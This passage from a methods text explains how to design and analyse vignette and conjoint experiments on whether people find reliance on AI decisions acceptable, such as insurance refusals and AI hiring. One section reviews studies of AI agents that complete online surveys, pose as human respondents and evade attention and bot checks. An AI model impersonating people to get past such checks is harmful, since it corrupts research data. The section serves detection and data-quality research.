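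A study of acceptable reliance needs to estimate interactions because the terms of the benchmark multiply. It also can't use only a fraction of the 72 vignettes without losing some balance. For each pair of levels to appear equally often, the number of vignettes must be divisible by nine (the combinations of stakes and confidence) and by eight (those of domain and reversibility), and the smallest such number is 72. Dülmer (2015) warns that this problem is common when factors have different prime numbers of levels, such as two and three.

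When perfect balance is out of reach, researchers look for a fraction with high D-efficiency. This measure combines how evenly the levels appear with how little the factors correlate:

D-efficiency = 100 × |X′X|^(1/p) / n

Here n is the number of vignettes, p is the number of quantities to estimate (including the overall average), and X is a table that codes each vignette's levels as numbers, with one row per vignette. The vertical bars stand for the determinant, which shrinks as the columns of X become more correlated. A perfectly balanced design scores 100, and Kleinewiese cites a guideline that anything above 90 is good enough for the social sciences.

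Researchers should check the correlations between factors as well as the D-efficiency, because a design can score above 90 even when two factors are substantially correlated. For example, a set of eight vignettes might have two factors, each at its high level in four vignettes. If both factors are high in three vignettes, both are low in three, and they differ in two, their correlation is 0.5 and the D-efficiency is 100 × (1 − 0.5²)^(1/3), or about 91.

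### Implausible combinations

Some combinations of levels make little sense, such as a life-threatening delay whose effects a pill can completely reverse a week later. But leaving them out limits which effects the researcher can estimate. If the researcher dropped the 12 vignettes in which a claimant is wrongly refused 10,000 pounds and gets it back, all the remaining 10,000-pound cases would involve final refusals, so the researcher could estimate the effect of the highest stakes only for final refusals.

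Odd combinations may do less harm than researchers fear. Bansak and Jenke (2025), in *Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs*, tracked respondents' eye movements and found that such combinations had only small and inconsistent effects on attention and choices. It makes sense to remove logically impossible combinations and keep unusual ones. In the claims study, all 72 vignettes are possible.

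### How many experts the study needs

Each respondent sees one level of a factor in a between-respondent design and several levels in a within-respondent design. A within-respondent design needs far fewer people because a strict person is strict about both versions, so strictness cancels out of the comparison. If people's general leniency varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the other figures are as in the calculation below, a study with one vignette per person would need about 17 times as many respondents to estimate the average effect of reversibility equally well. But seeing several versions also makes people react to the contrast between them, as in the slider experiments by Nussberger and colleagues.

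Suppose the main question is whether a final refusal lowers experts' ratings by a different amount from the public's. Each person rates four final refusals and four correctable ones, and the difference between the two averages estimates the effect of reversibility on that person. The researcher expects a residual standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is the scatter in a person's ratings that the factors don't explain. The true effect of reversibility also varies from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.6. With 250 experts and 1,000 members of the public, the calculation runs as follows:

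1. An average of four ratings has a variance of 1.5² / 4 = 0.5625. The difference between two such averages has twice that, 1.125.
2. Adding the real variation between people, 0.6² = 0.36, gives 1.485 per person.
3. Averaging over a group divides this by its size, which gives 1.485 / 250 = 0.00594 for the experts and 1.485 / 1,000 = 0.00149 for the public.
4. The variance of the difference between the groups is the sum, 0.00743. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.086.
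5. To have an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance at the 5 per cent level, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 0.24 points.

The same steps give the smallest detectable difference for other samples:

| Experts | Members of the public | Ratings per expert | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.36 |
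| 50 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 8 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 16 | 0.40 |

In a study with 50 experts, surveying ten times as many members of the public hardly reduces the smallest difference the study can detect. Collecting more ratings per expert helps somewhat, but even an unlimited number could not bring that difference below about 0.26, because the 50 experts may by chance care more or less about reversibility than experts in general.

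With 50 experts, the study would miss a true difference of 0.3 points about 60 per cent of the time, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the groups agree. Comparisons between two levels of a three-level factor are less precise because they use only two-thirds of the ratings. With 250 experts, the smallest detectable difference between claims of 100 and 10,000 pounds is about 0.28 points. The two standard deviations are guesses until a pilot study provides better estimates. If the residual standard deviation were 2 instead of 1.5, the figure of 0.24 would rise to 0.30.

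### What readers infer from a changed sentence

A large sample can't fix a vignette that changes more in the reader's mind than it does on the page. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, state the condition formally. Let B be a respondent's beliefs about all the background features of a case. Information equivalence holds if, for every respondent,

B(after reading version 1) = B(after reading version 2).

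Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because it only makes the groups alike before they read the vignette.

The researchers tested the condition on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then asked about ten background features of the country, mostly as they had been ten years earlier, so that the form of government could hardly have caused them. In the basic version, calling the country a democracy changed beliefs about all ten. For example, respondents were more likely to think that the country was rich, mainly Christian and an ally of the United States. Democracies often have these features, so these inferences were sensible, but the researchers had not wanted respondents to make them.

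Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies. Telling people to consider the situation in general terms did not help. Describing the country's military strength, trade and alliances made beliefs about these and closely related features more similar, but not beliefs about its region or religion. The most effective remedy was an "embedded natural experiment", a story in which chance determines the feature of interest. In this story, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. The army took power if the president died, and the country remained democratic otherwise. All versions led to the same conclusion that people are less willing to use force against a democracy. A violation of information equivalence doesn't always overturn a result, but researchers can't know whether it does without testing for it.

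In the claims study, "the refusal is final" may suggest that more is at stake than the stated sum. Readers might picture a poorer patient or a more callous insurer. Suppose final refusals lower the public's ratings by 2 points, 0.6 of them because people picture a patient who badly needs the money. Suppose also that experts who know how insurers work don't make this assumption, and their ratings fall by only 1.4 points. The 0.6-point gap is then a belief disagreement that could be mistaken for a weighting disagreement.

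The simplest remedy is to state the missing fact in every version, such as that the patient has enough savings to manage without the money. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes giving such information to some respondents and withholding it from others. If the public's ratings fall by 2 points without the sentence about savings and by 1.4 points with it, then 0.6 points of the fall depend on what people assume when the vignette doesn't mention savings. If the sentence also closes the gap between experts and the public, the two groups had been making different assumptions about the patient's savings.

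Researchers can't state everything in a vignette, because long vignettes tire people and added details prompt new inferences. For example, Dafoe and colleagues point out that setting their story in the Middle East would probably have strengthened the link between democracy and religion in readers' minds, since the two are more closely related there than in the world as a whole.

Chance can determine reversibility too. In the vignette, the insurer could start correcting wrong refusals on 1 April and refuse this claim on either 31 March or 2 April, depending on the version. Readers cannot infer anything about the patient's savings or the insurer's character from the date. But the date may make the final refusal seem especially unlucky, and the results would apply most directly to insurers that have recently changed their rules.

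A second remedy is to ask respondents about their beliefs after they have rated all eight vignettes. Researchers can show one vignette again and ask how well off the patient is, how careful the insurer is and how often the system makes mistakes. The average answers should be the same for final and correctable refusals. But respondents should think that the patient ends up with less money when the refusal is final, because the factor is meant to change that.

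The third is to interview people before the study. Zhu and colleagues held video interviews of 30 to 45 minutes with four people, who answered the questions aloud and explained the information on the labels in their own words. The researchers then revised the questionnaire and tested it on 30 participants. A study that compares groups needs interviews with members of each, since interviews with patients can't reveal what physicians take for granted. A useful question is "What do you think happens to the patient next?", because the answer often includes details that aren't in the vignette.

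### When whole stories differ

Many studies compare complete stories instead of changing one sentence at a time. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) gave each of 68 German clinicians one of three vignettes, assigned by the clinician's day of birth. In the first, an AI system in intensive care recommended a treatment that deviated from clinical guidelines. In the second, an emergency team under time pressure disagreed with an AI system about a patient's priority. In the third, a physician and a cancer patient discussed an AI recommendation tailored to the patient but not based on guidelines.

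The clinicians rated statements about explainability, trustworthiness and responsibility from 1 to 5. The statements on explainability included how important it was to fully understand the basis of the AI's decision. The average ratings were as follows:

| Statements about | Intensive care | Emergency triage | Cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 4.47 | 3.92 | 4.54 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.11 | 3.21 | 3.33 |
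| Responsibility | 4.36 | 4.16 | 4.45 |

Only the differences in explainability were statistically significant (p = 0.007). A clinician's day of birth is probably unrelated to their views on AI, so the stories likely caused these differences. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that these clinicians cared less about explanations in the triage story than in the other two.

Comparing the three stories can't establish why clinicians wanted less explanation in the triage story. They may want less when there is no time to read it. But the triage story also involved a team and an uncertain diagnosis, and in the other two stories the AI departed from guidelines, which gives a physician something to justify. Moldt and colleagues caution against attributing the difference to time pressure alone. To test time pressure, a researcher could keep the triage story and change only whether the team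 has two minutes or two hours. Separately varying whether the AI departs from guidelines would make this a 2 × 2 experiment.

The setting may still affect judgements of trustworthiness and responsibility, even though the ratings were similar across stories. With 21 to 24 clinicians per story and the spread of answers in this study, a comparison of two stories has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in trustworthiness only if the difference is at least about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. The three statements in each measure also correlated weakly with one another, especially those on responsibility, which makes real differences harder to detect. Some statements concerned following the AI's advice, but the researchers did not measure acceptance separately, so the results don't show in which story clinicians would find relying on the AI most acceptable.

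### Order, fatigue and respectable answers

A respondent who rates the first bad case 0 cannot rate a worse one lower. Order effects of this kind show up as answers clustered at the ends of the scale, or as ratings of the same vignette that depend on which vignettes came before it. Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020), in *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, tested whether showing the most extreme cases first helps. Their 408 students rated 20 vignettes each, and showing extreme cases first gave results similar to a random order. Sauer and colleagues recommend random order, which also spreads any remaining order effects evenly over the vignettes. They found no difference between vignettes written as running text and as tables, but caution that less educated samples might respond differently.

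Fatigue makes people read less and answer more uniformly, so the effects of the factors shrink towards the end. The researcher can check for this by comparing the first four vignettes with the last four. Suppose the effect of reversibility stays at 2 points among experts but falls from 2 to 1.5 among the public. The public's effect then averages 1.75 over all eight vignettes, and the gap of 0.25 between the groups is just large enough for the study with 250 experts to detect. To fix this, the researcher can shorten the questionnaire or compare the groups on only the first four vignettes.

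Even alert respondents skip details. *A Formal Test for Attribute Attendance in Conjoint Experiments* cites an eye-tracking study in which 122 people compared political candidates described by 11 features. They looked at only 45 to 71 per cent of the cells in the tables. People may ignore a fact because it makes no difference to them, so skipping is not always a sign of carelessness. The claims vignettes vary only four facts, so respondents can take them all in more easily.

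Respondents may also give the answer that makes them look good. Physicians, for example, might say that a colleague should always check because conscientious physicians are supposed to say so. Ratings alone can't distinguish these respondents from people who sincerely believe that every AI decision needs a check, because both groups give strict ratings that hardly change with the stakes. Moldt and colleagues recruited clinicians from a course on medical teaching, where the questionnaire also served as a reflection exercise. Moldt and colleagues suspect that these clinicians were especially attentive to responsibility, which may explain the high ratings in all three stories.

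Anonymous questionnaires and vignettes about strangers, rather than the respondent's own workplace, reduce the pressure to look good. If one factor is especially sensitive, the researcher can vary it between respondents, as the Austrian pay study did with gender. The researcher can also ask a random part of the sample how most of their colleagues would answer. If physicians consider unchecked reliance unacceptable but say that most colleagues would accept it, some may be hiding their own view, though others may be misjudging their colleagues.

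### Attention checks

Random answers shrink the measured effect of every factor, so a modest difference in attention can create a gap between groups. If reversibility changes attentive people's ratings by 2 points, and 20 per cent of the public but only 5 per cent of experts answer at random, the measured effect is 1.6 points for the public and 1.9 for experts.

An attention check, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, helps to identify careless respondents. If the check follows the vignettes, their content may affect who passes. A shocking case might make people more attentive, for example, and excluding those who fail would then leave groups that are no longer comparable. *Being Careful with Conjoints* therefore recommends measuring attention before respondents see the varied material. It also proposes checking whether people paid attention to the profiles themselves. The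 claims study could do this by showing everyone the same practice vignette and then asking what sum the patient requested.

A single failed check is weak evidence of inattention. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes the researcher Justin Sulik, who points out that people who are trying hard still have lapses. It is better to exclude only people who fail several checks, and to set that rule before collecting any data.

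Some respondents are dishonest rather than careless. The same article describes how Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, and colleagues studied suspicious accounts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. When the researchers showed these respondents pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, 96 per cent gave the Indian names, which suggested that they were in India and posing as Americans. Questions about impossible experiences, such as eating at a restaurant that doesn't exist, can catch people who say yes to everything. But Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that no single method reliably solves the problem, although removing bogus respondents generally improves the data.

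### AI-generated answers

AI-generated answers are harder to catch because they make sense. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys and evaded the usual checks. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) likewise suggests that checks designed for inattentive people may no longer distinguish people from machines. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping up an account on a panel that verifies identities and monitors behaviour over time. (One of them works for the panel company Prolific, and another used to advise it.)

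Estimates of how often survey workers use AI to complete submissions vary widely. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) linked ChatGPT histories donated by survey workers to 712,930 submissions. The workers had used ChatGPT in about 1 per cent of the submissions, and 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted ones. Half of the assisted submissions involved closed answers. The platform's detector for AI-written text does not cover closed answers, which include vignette ratings.

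*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* checked 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for agents that complete whole surveys. The researchers flagged 11 to 16 per cent of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 per cent everywhere else. The flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of modern AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify the results.

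*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. Between 6 and 41 per cent of respondents on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4 per cent of people the researchers had verified in person. If the tests caught every agent, and human respondents on the platforms failed as often as the verified people, agents would make up about 4 per cent of respondents on the best platform and 40 per cent on the worst. The two studies used different tests, and the first recruited only participants with high approval ratings, so their figures are not directly comparable. Both studies suggest that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

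An AI agent that pretends to belong to one of the groups is the worst case for a comparison of experts and the public. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that AI-simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look almost universal. An agent posing as a physician might similarly give the answers that people expect of physicians. The data would then show unusually uniform ratings within a group and an unusually large gap between groups.

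The text of an answer does not reliably show whether a person or an AI wrote it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 researchers said they had seen AI-generated answers in their studies, and the sign they mentioned most often was an AI-like writing style. A physician who writes fluently could be suspected too. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors easily recognise simple uses of AI but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole person. Data on how respondents behaved throughout the survey improved detection.

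The safest course is to recruit people with verified identities, record response times and mouse movements with their consent, and report the results with and without suspicious respondents. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* also recommends testing how sensitive the conclusions are to undetected AI answers. Suppose a final refusal lowers human ratings by 2 points and AI-generated ratings by 4. If 4 per cent of the public's answers come from AI, the measured effect is 2.08 points, and the error of 0.08 is too small to matter in the claims study. At 12 per cent, the error reaches 0.24 points, the smallest difference between groups that a study with 250 experts can reliably detect. If the experts come from a professional register and the public from an open website, nearly all of that error will be in the public's results and will look like a disagreement with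 the experts.

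## Estimating which factors drive judgments and where groups disagree

With 250 experts and 1,000 members of the public, the claims study would produce 10,000 ratings of how acceptable it is to refuse a claim without checking it. The groups' average ratings will almost always differ at least slightly. A statistical model helps the researcher work out whether a gap arises because one group is more lenient, because the groups weigh a factor differently, or because some people answered carelessly.

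### A model of a single rating

Take just one factor, whether a wrong refusal is correctable or final. The model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = a + b × x + u + w × x + e

The researcher sets x to −½ for a correctable refusal and +½ for a final one. Everyone in a group has the same a and b, each person has their own u and w, and each rating has its own e.

| Term | What it measures | What it can reveal |
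|---|---|---|
| a | The group's average rating | Baseline disagreement, if a differs between groups |
| b | How much a final refusal changes the group's average rating | Weighting disagreement, if b differs between groups |
| u | How much more lenient a person is than their group | Disagreement about leniency within a group |
| w | How far a person's reaction to a final refusal departs from their group's | Disagreement about weights within a group |
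| e | Whatever is left, such as a slip or a passing mood | Inconsistency |

Suppose experts have a = 7 and b = −2, so on average they rate correctable refusals 8 and final ones 6. One expert is half a point more lenient than the average expert (u = 0.5) and minds final refusals more (w = −0.6). This time, the expert also clicks slightly too high by chance (e = 0.4). This expert rates a final refusal 7 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 6.6.

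A study with more factors needs a b and a w for each factor. The claims study also needs a term for the interaction between stakes and reversibility, because the expected-loss benchmark multiplies the two.

Disagreement about beliefs has no separate term, because different assumptions about the claimant change b, just as different weights do. Random answers affect e, but they also pull a towards the middle of the scale and b towards zero.

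Software for multilevel models, which allow for differences both between groups and between people, estimates a and b for each group and how widely u and w vary within it. Calculating each person's effect directly, by subtracting their average rating of four correctable refusals from their average rating of four final ones, exaggerates disagreement. With the figures assumed for the claims study, the standard deviation is 0.6 for people's true effects but 1.2 for the calculated differences. If the average effect were −1, about 5 per cent of people would truly find final refusals more acceptable than correctable ones, but about 21 per cent would appear to.

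### Marginal means and AMCEs

Most published studies summarise their results with two simpler quantities. The marginal mean of a level is the average rating of vignettes that show it or, in a conjoint experiment, the share of profiles with that level that respondents choose. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the average change in the rating when one level replaces a reference level. For choices, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one feature changes and the others stay the same.

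Random assignment makes the AMCE easy to estimate as the difference between two marginal means. The experts' marginal means are 6 for final refusals and 8 for correctable ones, so their AMCE for a final refusal is 6 − 8 = −2, the same as their b.

Both quantities average over the other factors, so they depend on how often each level of those factors appears. Suppose a final refusal lowers ratings by 0.5 points when the claim is for 100 pounds, 1.5 when it is for 1,000 and 4 when it is for 10,000. In the claims study, where the three sums are equally common, the AMCE is −2. If 80 per cent of an insurer's real claims were for 100 pounds, 15 per cent for 1,000 and 5 per cent for 10,000, the average effect would be only about −0.8. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, warns researchers not to make all levels equally common without justification. The mix matters only if the factors interact,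 which they probably do in a study of acceptable reliance.

### Reference levels and differences between groups

AMCEs describe how a feature changes judgments within a group. Researchers often go further and compare AMCEs between groups to find out which group looks more favourably on a feature. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, show that such comparisons can mislead because they depend on the reference level. Consider these average ratings from three domains of the claims study:

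| Who refuses the claim | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurer | 7 | 5 |
| Bank | 7 | 7 |
| Court | 5 | 5 |

The groups agree about banks and courts and disagree only about insurers. But if the researcher chooses the insurer as the reference level, the AMCE of a bank is 0 for experts and +2 for the public, and the AMCE of a court is −2 for experts and 0 for the public. The public therefore appears more favourable to banks and courts than experts are. If the researcher chooses the bank instead, the AMCE of a court is −2 in both groups, and only the AMCE of an insurer differs.

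Leeper and his co-authors found this problem in published articles, where the apparent differences between groups had an "arbitrary sign, size, and significance". With a two-level factor such as reversibility, changing the reference level only reverses the signs. With three or more levels, changing it can make groups that agree appear to differ, or hide a real difference.

Leeper and colleagues recommend reporting marginal means, which need no reference level. They also recommend an omnibus F-test, which checks all the differences between groups at once. The researcher fits one model in which the factor effects are the same for every group and another in which they may all differ, then tests whether the second fits better than chance would explain. The result is the same whichever reference level the researcher picks.

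*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment on how to regulate AI, follows this advice. It compares marginal means between people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly and everyone else. (Passing such a quiz does not make someone an AI expert, so this comparison concerns knowledge within the public.)

Researchers need AMCEs as well as marginal means to see how groups disagree. Suppose experts give correctable refusals an average rating of 8 and final refusals a 6, while the public gives them a 7 and a 5. The experts' marginal means are one point higher at both levels, but the AMCE is −2 in both groups. The groups differ in leniency but give finality the same weight. In a forced choice, researchers can't detect a difference in leniency from marginal means, because the average across all profiles is always 50 per cent.

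### Averages that hide opposed camps

A factor can matter a great deal to individuals and still have no average effect when its effects on different people cancel out. Suppose 1,000 members of the public rate how acceptable it is for a bank or a court to rely on an AI system's refusal without checking it. Some believe that a claimant in court is entitled to a judge's attention, while others distrust judges and would rather rely on the AI system.

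| Camp | Bank | Court | Effect of a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 people who want a judge's attention | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 400 people who distrust judges | 5 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| All 1,000 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |

The AMCE of a court is zero in this public because the two camps' opposing preferences cancel out. It would also be zero among experts who were all indifferent between banks and courts, so the public and the experts would appear to agree perfectly if we compared only their AMCEs. The standard deviation of w in the rating model would distinguish the two groups, since it is 1.2 in this public and zero among the experts.

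*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out that researchers often conclude that a factor doesn't matter when its AMCE has a narrow confidence interval around zero. Such an interval shows only that the average effect is small.

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) proved in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can even have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. In one of their examples, which Imai reproduces, five voters choose between a man and a woman from each of two parties. Three care most about party, always prefer the Republican, and prefer the man when both candidates belong to the same party. The other two care most about gender and always prefer a woman.

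When a man and a woman from the same party compete, the man wins by three votes to two. But the AMCE averages over all possible pairs of candidates. Each candidate faces three opponents, and five voters judge each pair, so a candidate can win up to 15 votes. The two men win 14 of a possible 30 votes and the two women win 16, so the AMCE of being a man is 14/30 − 16/30 = −1/15. Being a man lowers a candidate's average support even though most voters prefer men, because gender decides more choices for the two voters who prefer women than for the three who prefer men.

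According to Imai, the dispute over the AMCE is about whether it is useful for studying elections, not about the mathematics. Its defenders interpret it as the average change in a candidate's share of the vote. In studies of acceptable reliance, the AMCE's usefulness likewise depends on the question. An insurer can use AMCEs to find which safeguard would raise average acceptance most, but a regulator who wants to state that most people object more to final refusals needs to know how many people do.

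Abramson and colleagues show how to calculate upper and lower limits for that number from conjoint data. A more direct approach is to have people rate two versions of a vignette that differ only in whether the refusal is final, and count how many rate the final refusal lower. Some ratings will fall by chance, so a random part of the sample should rate the identical vignette twice to show how often this happens.

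Researchers don't always know which respondents belong to which group. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) presents a statistical model that sorts respondents with similar patterns of choices into clusters and estimates the AMCEs separately for each cluster. The researcher must choose the number of clusters, and the paper reports results for two and three. A cluster that appears with only one of these settings is somewhat less credible.

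Searching for groups that disagree, using characteristics such as age, education and profession, easily produces false discoveries. Testing whether the effect of each of four factors varies with each of ten personal characteristics takes 40 tests. If no real differences exist and the tests are independent, two will still be significant at the 5 per cent level on average, and the chance of at least one significant result is 87 per cent. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) compares methods for such searches and proposes one that rarely produces false positives, provided that only a few factors affect people's decisions. In the claims study, the researcher can specify the comparison of experts with the public in advance and label every other comparison as exploratory.

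### Noisy answers that look like disagreement

Respondents sometimes choose the option they like less because they misread a line, lose interest or click on the wrong button. Let t be the probability that a choice flips in this way, and s the share of people who truly prefer a certain option. The share who choose it is then

s × (1 − t) + (1 − s) × t = (1 − 2t) × s + t.

An AMCE is a difference between two such shares, so the final t cancels out:

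observed effect = (1 − 2t) × true effect.

Suppose adding a human check raises the probability of choosing a system by 0.25 among both experts and laypeople, but laypeople answer less carefully:

| Group | True effect | t | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Laypeople | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The experts appear to care 60 per cent more about the human check, although the two groups care equally. A larger sample would only make this false difference more statistically significant. A little carelessness can produce it. If a fifth of the experts chose at random and the rest made no mistakes, half of the random choices would be right by luck, and t would be 0.10.

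A repeated task makes it possible to estimate t. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right, with probability (1 − t)², or if both are flipped, with probability t². The rate of agreement is therefore 1 − 2t(1 − t), which gives

1 − 2t = √(2 × agreement − 1).

Experts with t = 0.10 would agree with themselves 82 per cent of the time, and laypeople with t = 0.25 would 62.5 per cent of the time. The formula gives 1 − 2t = 0.8 for the experts and 0.5 for the laypeople. Dividing the observed effects by these numbers gives 0.25 for both groups.

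Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues developed this correction in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2026), after rerunning eight published political science experiments with new respondents. Each person answered five tasks and then saw the first one again with the left and right profiles swapped. On average, people chose the same profile 77 per cent of the time, with a range of 73 to 81 per cent across experiments. At 75 per cent agreement, t is about 0.15 and observed effects are about 71 per cent of their true size. None of the 9,472 respondents across the project's surveys reported noticing the repeated task.

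Agreement didn't vary systematically with the content of the profiles, so one value of t can serve for all the factors in an experiment. But agreement varied between kinds of people, and was often lower among younger, non-white and male respondents, so comparing experts with the public requires a separate estimate of t for each group.

The correction always makes the effect within a group larger, but it can enlarge, shrink or reverse a difference between groups. Clayton and colleagues calculated 1,870 differences in AMCEs between subgroups in their replications. The correction enlarged 82 per cent of them, shrank 12 per cent and reversed the sign of 5 per cent. In one case, concerning Hainmueller and Hopkins's 2015 immigration experiment, women and men appeared to differ by 4 percentage points in how they judged immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorisation. After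 the correction, the difference was half a percentage point and no longer significant.

With few experts, the estimate of t is imprecise. If 82 per cent of 50 experts give the same answer twice, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their rate of agreement is about 71 to 93 per cent. An observed effect of 0.20 could then correspond to a true effect between about 0.22 and 0.31, even before allowing for uncertainty in the observed effect. With 250 experts, the range is about 0.23 to 0.27.

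Researchers can also estimate t from an old survey that had no repeated task. People answer more consistently when two tasks are more alike. Clayton and her co-authors extrapolated this trend to identical tasks, and their estimates came close to the direct ones in all eight replications.

The formula applies only to choices between two options. In ratings, errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low add scatter without changing the average effect, but random answers shrink that effect. Researchers can still repeat a vignette to see whether one group answers less consistently than the other, but to correct for the difference they would have to make assumptions about how the errors arise.

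### Human involvement, appeals and errors in AI hiring

The hiring experiment in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) uses most of these tools. Its participants were 1,919 American job seekers recruited through Prolific. Each chose between two AI hiring systems eight times and rated how acceptable both were on a five-point scale.

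The systems differed in six features. The AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. It wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The other four features were each present or absent: an explanation, an independent audit for bias, an appeal to a human reviewer after a rejection, and an opt-out that let applicants ask for a human evaluation from the start.

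The table shows how much each feature changed a system's chance of being chosen, in percentage points. It also shows how much that effect changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval.

| Feature | Effect on choice | Change in the effect as errors rise |
|---|---|---|
| A human is involved | +27.2 | −4.6 (−6.7 to −2.5) |
| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 (−2.0 to 2.2) |
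| Opt-out | +12.9 | +0.5 (−1.6 to 2.6) |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 (−1.1 to 3.0) |
| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 (−0.9 to 3.2) |

Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.5 percentage points, about as much as involving a human. Participants chose 32 per cent of systems when the AI decided alone, 57.5 per cent when it screened applicants first and 60.4 per cent when it only made suggestions. The features ranked in a similar order in the acceptability ratings. Human involvement mattered much more in this experiment than in the German hospital experiment, where the AI's autonomy explained little of people's support, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why.

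The researchers wanted to know whether applicants value procedures only because they correct mistakes. If so, an appeal should be worth more when the system makes more mistakes, as the expected-loss benchmark also implies. But the value of an appeal hardly changed with the error rate. It raised a system's chance by 15 percentage points at the lowest error rate, and would have raised it by 45 points at the highest error rate if its value had grown in proportion to the errors.

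A non-significant change alone would be weak evidence of this, so Wang and colleagues used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a set margin. Before examining the data, they decided to treat a change of up to 5 percentage points in either direction as negligible. They then checked whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lay within that margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one to rule out an increase of more than 5 points and the other to rule out a decrease of more than 5.

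Appeal, opt-out, explanation and bias audit all passed with a margin of 5 points, and appeal and opt-out would also have passed with a margin of 3. Human involvement failed at 5 points and would have passed only with a wider margin, such as 7. These results fill a gap left by the British experiment on visas and parking permits, whose report doesn't cover how accuracy and appeals interacted.

Noise could have hidden a change in the value of an appeal, because flipped answers shrink interactions as well as average effects. The published estimates aren't corrected for this. If the job seekers were as consistent as the average respondent in the eight replications by Clayton and colleagues, all the effects would be about 1.36 times as large. The effect of human involvement would be 37 points instead of 27, and the interval for appeals would be about −2.7 to +3.0. All four features that passed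 with the 5-point margin would still pass, even at 73 per cent agreement, the lowest rate in those replications.

Some other findings depended on the statistical model. The main analysis measured effects in percentage points. As a check, the researchers used a logit model, which measures how much each effect multiplies the odds. An increase from 20 to 40 per cent and one from 50 to 73 per cent both multiply the odds by about 2.7, but the first is 20 percentage points and the second is 23. An interaction can therefore appear on one scale but not on the other.

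The advantage of human involvement was 28.5 percentage points when the system's error rate was 10 per cent, 28.9 at 20 per cent and 23.9 at 30 per cent. The drop was highly significant in percentage points but not in the logit model (p = 0.21), so Wang and colleagues don't conclude that people value human involvement less when a system makes more errors. An appeal also seemed to add 2.5 points more when a human was already involved (p = 0.02), but this interaction wasn't significant in the logit model either (p = 0.31). Interactions of this size that are significant on only one scale aren't reliable enough to base a policy on.

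The experiment offers only limited evidence about disagreement between applicants. Among the 1,911 people who saw systems both with and without human involvement, 77 per cent chose the systems with a human more often. The rest may not actually prefer to have the AI decide alone, because eight choices per person are too few to identify individual preferences reliably. When the researchers simulated choices by people who all had the same preference, the difference between how often each person chose the two kinds of system had a standard deviation of 0.27, compared with 0.30 in the real data. Most of the variation between individuals could therefore be due to chance.

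Human involvement raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.9 points among women and 25.3 among men. This comparison was exploratory, and noise in the answers could explain the difference. If women gave the same answer to a repeated task 78 per cent of the time and men 71 per cent, the true effects for the two groups would be almost identical. That difference in consistency is plausible, since men were often less consistent than women in the surveys by Clayton and colleagues.

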